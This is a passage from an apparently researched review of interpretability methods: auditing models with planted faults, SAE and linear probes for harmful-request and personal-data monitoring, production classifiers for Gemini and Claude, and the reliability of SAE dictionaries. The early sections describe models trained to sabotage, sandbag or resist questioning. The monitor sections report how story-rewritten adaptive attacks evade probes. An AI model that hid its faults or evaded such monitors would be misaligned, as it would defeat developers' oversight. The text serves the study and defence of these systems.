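Planted faults may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a short round of training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops during broad training may be more diffuse. Their results also suggest that success depends on unrealistic clues. Most tools worked best on models trained on documents that describe the fault, but developers seldom train a model on descriptions of a fault it is supposed to hide. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group to audit, models that learned from conversations and were then trained with KTO.

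In other respects, contests may be harder than real investigations. The AuditBench models were trained to resist questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not try to hide its Russian. Outputs also do not always reveal enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a contest by Taylor and co-workers in which investigators without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. The strong results of output-based tools on AuditBench may therefore not extend to faults that leave few traces in text.

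Planting a fault can accidentally create others. In the first version of AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the desired answer. The affected models learned to continue a conversation by inventing the user's next reply. The researchers discovered this while reading the agents' transcripts, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In a contest, an agent that reported this fault would have scored nothing for it, because it wasn't the planted one.

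The investigators in most of these contests also know there is something to find. An audit before release must allow for the model being sound, so false alarms matter as well as missed faults. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two. Someone who knew there were three and chose at random would get the same result one time in ten. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behaviour, so the result supports audits for open sabotage but not for hidden motives.

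## Detecting harmful requests and personal data with features or linear probes

After a release, a developer can monitor the model's activations to flag harmful requests, private data or false statements in live traffic. The model already computes these activations to answer, so running a small classifier on them adds almost no computation. Having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service. The developer knows what to look for, unlike an auditor searching for an unknown fault, and can usually collect labelled examples. Those conditions favour a linear probe, but several teams have tested whether sparse features could do better.

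An SAE probe is a classifier that takes feature values as input instead of the activation itself. The developer typically ranks features by the contrastive method, keeps the top few, and fits one weight to each, just as a linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. Because there are so few features, a person can read the label of every one that contributes to a decision. Researchers also hoped that a classifier with few inputs would not fit accidental patterns in its training examples, and would therefore classify unfamiliar requests more accurately.

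### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The classifier had to recognise requests made with harmful intent, whether or not the model would refuse them. For training, the researchers took harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and turned others into harmless requests that still looked dangerous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A second test set of 3,850 examples came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were absent from the 4,046 training examples.

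The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe on the full activation scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fitted them and did well on new examples of the same kind. The researchers had expected these features to do better than the linear probe on the shifted data, but they did distinctly worse. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

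The SAE's dictionary caused part of the problem. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar data but by 0.048 on shifted data, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained further on chat. This probe could use every direction in the reconstruction, so the limit on the number of features can't explain the loss. The reconstruction error must have contained information that helped the original probe with unfamiliar requests. However, SAEs could hardly have beaten the original probe in this test, because its score left almost no room for improvement.

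Smith and colleagues then gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. They wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also found SAEs weaker than simpler methods at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The clear successes were mostly on niche tasks. The team argued that convincing uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were a major advance. It planned instead to compare models and to study models with planted deception and models that reason at length.

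### A comparison on 113 datasets

A single task might suit features badly, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, with subjects ranging from grammar to whether ChatGPT had written a text. To find out whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives, they chose the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset using validation data, then recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes were useful, the test score should have risen.

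With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tried four harder conditions:

- little data, with as few as two training examples;
- imbalance, with positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data;
- label noise, with up to half the training labels flipped at random;
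- shifted test data on eight datasets, for example after translation into another language.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the conditions. In the last two, the researchers could no longer use validation data to identify the best method, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the usual form of linear probe. Logistic regression generalised better to the shifted data. In one failure, a feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was strongly active on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

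These tests used only the activation at the last token, which may miss something mentioned earlier. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024 when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the rival method still used only the last token. They then added an attention probe, which combines the activations hₜ of all tokens:

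score = Σₜ aₜ · (w·hₜ), where aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·hₛ)

Here w measures the evidence at each token, q sets that token's weight, and training fits both. With this method among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins in 46 datasets, but the paper says this test used 60, so the exact rates are unreliable. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a companion post, describes the same pattern throughout the project, where SAEs showed early gains that disappeared once the researchers found a stronger baseline.

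Results were more favourable to features in an OpenAI study, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). It used a dictionary of about 512,000 features to detect harassment, violence and wrong factual answers from GPT-4o's activations. SAE probes that used each feature's highest value over the text generally beat linear probes on the last token. For harassment, ten features were enough to be competitive when labels were plentiful. All the probes were much better at recognising GPT-4o's own wrong answers than GPT-4o was when asked directly.

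However, Tillman and Mossing did not include an attention probe, so their comparison does not show whether the gain came from the features or from using the whole text. They also tested shifts from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In two of the four comparisons, SAE probes generalised worse than linear probes. Another method did better with few labels and usually still performed well under the shifts. It appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and trains a linear probe on the activation that follows. This method needs extra computation for each check but does not need a dictionary.

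*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also reports that SAE features beat classifiers trained on ordinary activations and could recognise toxic text in languages absent from training. Kantamneni and colleagues object that its baseline probes used only a single token. The positive results may therefore depend on the same weakness in the baselines.

### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agents

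The best case for features in a working product comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Many of its customers write in Japanese. To protect customers' privacy, the developers could train the classifier only on synthetic messages, although it had to work on real ones.

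Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside Rakuten's main model and used Llama's activations to classify every token. This takes more compute than reading activations the main model has already computed, because Llama has to process each message as well. The SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on English and Japanese text. Goodfire fed these features to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. For comparison, some probes applied decision trees to the original activations. Two others used attention, one on the original activations and one on the SAE's features.

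The SAE probe found a larger share of the personal data than any other probe. Its lead over the probes on the original activations was especially large on real messages. It was more robust when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels. However, it did worse than the ordinary probe on invented messages that were all in English.

Goodfire's SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96% at finding personal data, compared with 51% when Goodfire simply asked the same Llama model to find it. The probe also cost less than larger language models that did the task about as well, from 10 times less than GPT-5 Mini to 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1. These figures show the value of reading activations, but they don't compare probes with and without an SAE. A probe without an SAE would save about as much.

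Fine-tuning a small model was a strong alternative to the SAE probe. Goodfire trained a version of DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama, on the same invented data. It did as well as the SAE probe when a prediction had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, and better when covering at least half of the item was enough. Goodfire argues that a developer already running Llama can add more probes with little extra compute and without affecting the existing ones. That is a good reason to use probes for many separate tasks, but it applies to ordinary linear probes too.

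Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. It sells interpretability tools, including the platform that Balsam, Deng and colleagues (2024) announced in *Goodfire Ember*, and one of its sales pages promotes the Rakuten work with savings of 15 to 500 times. The real test messages contain private data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire staff, list personal data among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than ordinary activations. Rakuten's decision to deploy the SAE probe is still evidence that it worked well enough to be useful, even if the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

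### Why features help on some tasks and not others

A linear probe learns a direction for the developer's own definition of the target, whereas an SAE probe has to build that definition from features already in the dictionary. Suppose a request is harmful if it asks about weapons and is not part of a story. A weapons feature alone would also flag requests for fiction that involves weapons. Giving a fiction feature a negative weight would solve this, but only if the dictionary has a suitable one. A linear probe can use the direction for fiction even if the SAE left it in the reconstruction error.

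Harmful intent may be especially difficult to detect. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may not reduce to a few simple concepts, and that its definition depends partly on the labellers' values. Email addresses and phone numbers are more concrete, and a classifier can often recognise them from a few neighbouring tokens. This difference may explain why features did better at Rakuten than on DeepMind's task.

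Goodfire offers other explanations. Moving from invented to real messages may be a larger change than the shifts in earlier studies. Its dictionary was also small, with 8 features for each number in the activation instead of the more usual 32. A larger dictionary is more likely to split a concept into narrow features, some of which may not appear in a small training set. The Japanese text may have mattered too, since Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese. Goodfire did not separate the effects of these possible causes.

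Features might also help when labels are scarce, because the SAE has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text, but the evidence for this is weak. Qwen's toxicity rule worked with a tenth of its labelled examples, but the team did not compare it with a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit even with very small training sets. A developer with few labels should therefore try both methods before training a dictionary.

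The advantage of features is clearer when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests very well, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. A probe could have scored well by learning this difference, so the researchers removed it and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. Features therefore probably contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score on shifted data.

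Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery with the dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, where a feature for full stops did well because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with one. They could have found this without an SAE, since an ordinary linear probe run over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text was most active on punctuation. But this method gives one list of examples for the whole classifier, while an SAE's dictionary separates several possible causes and often already has labels for them. Smith and colleagues were unsure they would have noticed the question marks without an SAE.

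Discovery and detection can be separate stages of the same project. A developer can use features to find an unexpected pattern, collect examples of it, and then train a probe to detect it. Anthropic's monitoring of training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview was closer to the first stage, because Anthropic used features to select transcripts for further investigation. A monitor that automatically blocks requests belongs to the second stage, and developers need to measure its error rates.

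### Monitors for Gemini and Claude

Google's production work closely followed the negative result. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Four of the paper's authors had worked on DeepMind's test of harmful intent, and Engels had co-led the study of 113 datasets. According to the paper, its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

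Long prompts were a major difficulty. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten consecutive ones describe an attack. If those ten each score 5 and the other 990 each score −1, the average is −0.94, and a probe with a threshold of zero misses the attack. Using the highest token score catches it, but a single misleading token in a harmless prompt would cause a false alarm. The probe Google selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which is 5 in this example.

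The following error rates from Kramár and colleagues show the trade-off. The harmless long prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last column is a weighted average over all the tests, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Weighted error |
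|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe's weighted error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe was trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But it missed more than two fifths of the adaptive attacks, in which a language model had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story, while Flash missed about a fifth. A probe with a low weighted error can therefore still protect poorly against a determined attacker.

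The researchers also combined the two classifiers in a system that uses the probe's decision when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the rest of the requests to Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the improvement in accuracy is tentative, but the cost saving is large.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe checks every exchange while Claude is writing its answer. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual token has less effect. If the probe flags an exchange, the system passes it to a second stage, which combines a probe with a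 separate language model trained as a classifier. The probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so they are harder to evade together than alone.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that running the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add about 1% more computation. In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system's refusal rate on harmless requests was 0.05%. A shadow deployment normally means that a system runs on real traffic without acting on its decisions. In 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability. This result applies to both stages together, so it doesn't show how well the linear probe would work alone.

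Neither company describes using sparse features in these monitors, although Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of Anthropic's paper, led one of the first studies of SAEs in language models in 2023. Both companies train their probes on the model's ordinary activations. Among these production systems, only Rakuten's detector uses sparse features, and it runs on a separate model.

Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. Its first authors were Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who had both co-authored the negative result. The reasons Smith and colleagues gave in March for keeping SAEs available help explain the decision. They expected features to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and they thought more research was worthwhile because it is hard to tell whether a flaw in SAEs is permanent or fixable with better training. They also noted that developers can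 use an open model's dictionary to examine a dataset before training a classifier on a different model.

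## How far the dictionaries themselves can be trusted

Only some of an SAE's flaws can be fixed. Some features reflect the random numbers that initialized the dictionary rather than anything in the model. A developer who counts, steers or ablates a feature assumes otherwise, and some of the usual quality scores don't reveal the problem.

### Retraining with another seed

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much a dictionary depends on the random seed that sets its starting weights. They trained several SAEs on the same activations with different seeds, and counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. This threshold is lenient, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but only 47% to 63% of features met it in five models. Paulo and Belrose, whose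 work they cite, had found that 30% of features were shared on Llama-3-8B.

A feature without a match may still be meaningful. Suppose a model has 100,000 real features and each dictionary learns a random 20,000 of them. Two dictionaries would share only about 20% of their features, although all of them are real. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and co-workers, who found that the groups of directions that features span mostly recur even when individual features don't. The main risk is therefore that a developer treats one dictionary as a complete list, or concludes that a model lacks a concept because the dictionary has no feature for it. Training a second dictionary and keeping the features that recur is a simple check, but it doubles the training compute.

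### Why the most important features recurred least

Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to the model recur less often across runs than other features, though they should recur more often. They ranked features by how much ablating each one raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the activation vector at a few tokens. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction well but can do so in many ways.

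Suppose the activation is (100, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and a value of 100 rebuilds it exactly. Two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a value of 62.5, also rebuild it exactly, because their second components cancel. Ablating the first of these two leaves (50, −37.5), which adds a large error in the second component, where the original value was zero. The feature therefore looks very important, although the damage comes mostly from breaking the cancellation. With thousands of dimensions, training with a different seed can produce a different set of cancelling features.

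An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its value is 100, while the pair's values add up to 125. Adding an L1 penalty to a top-k SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The same kind of penalty created false chat-only features in crosscoders, but here it makes important features more reproducible.

Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. A developer with an existing dictionary can instead exclude from the ranking the features that partly align with the dominant direction. This removed at most 4% of the live features and worked about as well, without retraining. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary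 recurred, so the remedies mainly change which features rank highest.

Crosscoders have the same problem. When Delisle and Tan trained them on two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, about 3% of the 50 most important features recurred. After they removed the dominant direction from both inputs, 93% did. A developer who compares checkpoints should remove this direction before drawing strong conclusions from the highest-ranked features.

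### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides a broad feature into narrower ones. This splitting may be useful if the developer wants detail. Absorption is more misleading because the broad feature keeps its label but stops responding to some of the cases the label covers.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1), so its activation on "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both features, each with a value of 1. But if the dictionary's "short" feature points along (0.71, 0.71), it alone can rebuild the activation with a value of 1.41. The L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active features from two to one, so any sparsity rule favours this solution. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short".

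If a text contains 1,000 words that start with S, and 300 of them are absorbed by their own narrower features, the general feature activates on only 700. Someone who reads the passages where it is active will find an S word every time and may never notice the missing 30%. Ablating the general feature also leaves the first-letter information for an absorbed word such as "short" in place. Similarly, a feature for dangerous requests could miss those about explosives if a narrower feature had absorbed them.

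Developers can detect absorption by testing the feature on labelled examples outside its top passages. A linear probe helps because it can learn the concept's direction, (1, 0), directly. If the probe detects the concept in "short" and the feature doesn't, other features active on that word may have absorbed it. Without this check, a developer can easily mistake absorption for a gap in the model's knowledge.

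Splitting and absorption may also explain why a bigger dictionary isn't always better. He et al. trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B. At the same number of active features, the larger SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than the smaller ones. He et al. suggest splitting and absorption as causes but did not measure either.

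### Scores that partly random dictionaries can match

A good score on a standard test is weak evidence for a dictionary if random features score nearly as well. Korznikov and co-workers (2026), cited in Xiao and Wilson's *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the dictionary kept random values. The partly random versions scored nearly as well on interpretability, probing and editing. SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also produce features that look interpretable, possibly because text already has a sparse structure that a random network largely preserves.

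The more features a developer searches, the more likely it is that one will match the labels by chance. Suppose each feature is active in a random half of all texts, and the developer has 16 labelled texts. A given feature then has a 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, chance of matching all 16 labels, so a dictionary of 65,536 such features would contain one perfect match on average. Real features are less evenly active and depend on one another, but the developer still needs to test the best-matching feature on new examples.

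These results weaken the claim that a dictionary is good because a language model can explain most of its features. A developer can measure the benefit of training by putting a partly random dictionary through the same procedure as the trained one and reporting the difference. The results don't undermine experiments that included random controls, such as the steering tests by Vetter and colleagues and Anthropic's honeypot test, in which random features caused little or no misalignment.

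Artificial data allows a stricter test because the true features are known. Xiao and Wilson mixed 16 known directions in eight dimensions, then stretched some dimensions up to 100 times more than others. The stretching loses no information, but it gives errors in the stretched dimensions more weight when an SAE is trained. Undoing it raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when the true directions were those from before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they belonged to the stretched space. The best scaling therefore depends on how the data arose, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

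### What the unexplained part costs

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can affect the model's predictions. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced one layer's activations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the reconstructions of a top-k SAE that used 64 features per token, which raised the next-token loss by 0.10. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the model gave the correct token about 10% less probability on average.

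Their own design reduced the loss to 0.20 below the unmodified model's, but the comparison is flawed. For each token, the method chooses which layer to reconstruct by calculating how strongly each layer affects the probability of the true next token. The choice can therefore reveal information about that token, and there is no true next token when a model generates new text.

Variance explained is an unreliable guide to this damage. When He and colleagues doubled the number of active features from 80 to 160, the variance explained changed little but the model's predictions generally improved. Massive activations make the measure even less reliable. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

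FVU = w · FVU_dominant + (1 − w) · FVU_rest.

If the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly but fails to explain 30% of the remaining variance leaves just 0.3% of the total unexplained (0.01 × 0.3). Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a reported score of 99.96% of variance explained, but they left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

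One check of public dictionaries divides the error outside the dominant direction by the total error. A ratio near 1 means the usual score is not distorted. The median was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope.

The *Qwen-Scope* figure should be read with caution because the Qwen team removed extreme activations from the training data without stating the cutoff. The table gives Delisle and Tan's results for three layers, from dictionaries with 65,536 features, 50 of them active per token. The last column excludes tokens whose activations were more than ten times the median length, about 0.8% of tokens. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

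| Layer | Unexplained, all tokens | Unexplained outside the dominant direction, all tokens | Unexplained, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 178.4 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 20.8 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The usual score makes the layer 7 dictionary look useless, although that dictionary explains about three quarters of the variance on ordinary tokens. It also makes the layer 30 dictionary look four times as accurate as it is on ordinary tokens. Developers should report the score without the extreme tokens and ignore feature readings on those tokens. Ignoring these readings is especially important for rules like Qwen's toxicity filter, which flags a text if one feature is active on a single token.

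### What label scores measure

Automatic label scores depend on which language models write and check the labels. Delisle and Tan had one model explain a feature from passages where it was active and another use the explanation to predict the feature's activity on new passages, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance. For the 100 most important features of a Pythia-1.4B dictionary, the average score was 0.55 when Qwen2.5-32B explained and Mistral-Small-24B checked, and 0.67 when they swapped roles. Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training the dictionary raised the scores to 0.73 and 0.74, so many of the hard-to-label features were probably by-products of massive activations. The same change lowered the scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

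These tests compare active passages with randomly chosen inactive ones, so they can still give a high score to a label that is much too broad, like the one for "stop" described earlier. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of a million passages, and a checker using its label picks 95 of them and 1% of the rest. The score will be high because the checker nearly always picks an active passage over a random inactive one. But the label matches about 10,100 passages, and the feature is active in fewer than 1% of them.

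Absorption creates a similar problem, since a label based only on passages where the feature is active can't account for the cases the feature misses. A better test would include passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature, such as "short" for a "starts with S" feature. It would measure false alarms and misses separately and estimate how often each occurs in real text. Even a label that passes this test describes only when the feature is active, so the feature's steering effect needs the separate tests described earlier.

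### The cost of covering every layer

The simplest way to cover a model is to train one dictionary per layer, but Zeng and colleagues note that the training and storage required grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Following a concept from one layer to the next also requires matching features across dictionaries, as with separate dictionaries for checkpoints.

By a rough calculation, training a full set of *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B would add a little over 2% to the model's training compute if the dictionaries needed 1% as many tokens as the model did. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running it takes about two. The dictionaries have about 54 billion weights, so training them takes roughly 324 billion operations per token, plus 54 billion to run the model and compute its activations. Training the 27-billion-parameter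 model takes about 162 billion per token. This is an upper estimate for top-k designs, which can skip much of the decoder's work.

Saving the activations for reuse takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, 64 layers of 5,120 numbers take about 0.66 megabytes per token, or 655 terabytes for a billion tokens. Recomputing the activations avoids this storage but requires running the model again for each new dictionary.

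Developers often save money by training dictionaries that cover only part of a model. Using 14 GPUs, He and colleagues trained dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B but only for the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B. Arad and colleagues found the features best suited to steering mostly in the last third of a model, so a developer may need the layers that such a release omits. Even dictionaries for every layer can miss concepts. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quotes Anthropic's warning that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet might take more computing power than training the model did.

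The training text also limits what a dictionary can contain. He et al. used chat models but trained the dictionaries on educational web pages, which contain few refusals or chat markers. A dictionary trained on a base model may also miss concepts that fine-tuning introduced, as described earlier. For work on chat behaviour, it makes sense to include conversations in the training text and check reconstruction on them separately. A developer looking for an unknown fault can't be sure which text to include, as the contest to audit a model with a hidden motive showed.

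### Reading neurons directly

Researchers accept these drawbacks of dictionaries because they assume that a model's own neurons each respond to too many unrelated things for anyone to interpret them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this assumption is mostly wrong for modern models. He studied the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, which help compute what each layer adds to the residual stream. Each of these neurons can have a positive or negative output, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole".

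In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks neurons seem to mix unrelated things because they generalise in steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

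Part of the apparent progress comes from a change in standards. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. His 2023 project interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz warns against directly comparing that 1.7% with the 90% reported for Qwen.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look mixed. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The objection is serious because people can often invent a theme that connects a list of examples. A theme is more convincing if it predicts new cases. Cammarata reinterprets a famous image-model neuron that responds to cat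 faces and car fronts as a detector of V shapes, and reports that V-shaped flames also activate it, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later concluded, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. They included random directions as a baseline, and the results on partly random dictionaries suggest that such a baseline is essential. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" both on a prompt about who wrote a Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so it has the same effect on inputs that look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.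 This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, since a neuron could still do unrelated jobs at different times.

If the claim holds, developers could avoid several of the problems above. Neurons are part of the model, so reading them leaves no reconstruction error, doesn't depend on a dictionary's seed and requires no second network. Developers would still need accurate labels for the neurons, and a large model has millions of them. Nanda is also concerned, the Hindustan Times reports, that understanding each neuron doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a harmful plan could depend on a combination of neurons that each look harmless.

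Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A developer who wanted to steer or monitor a broad tendency, such as a toxic persona, would probably also have to combine many neurons. If the tendency is known, a linear probe can learn the combination from examples. To find unknown faults, a developer could use either labelled neurons or SAE features, and AuditBench would be a good place to compare the two, with equally good search tools and equal labelling effort.
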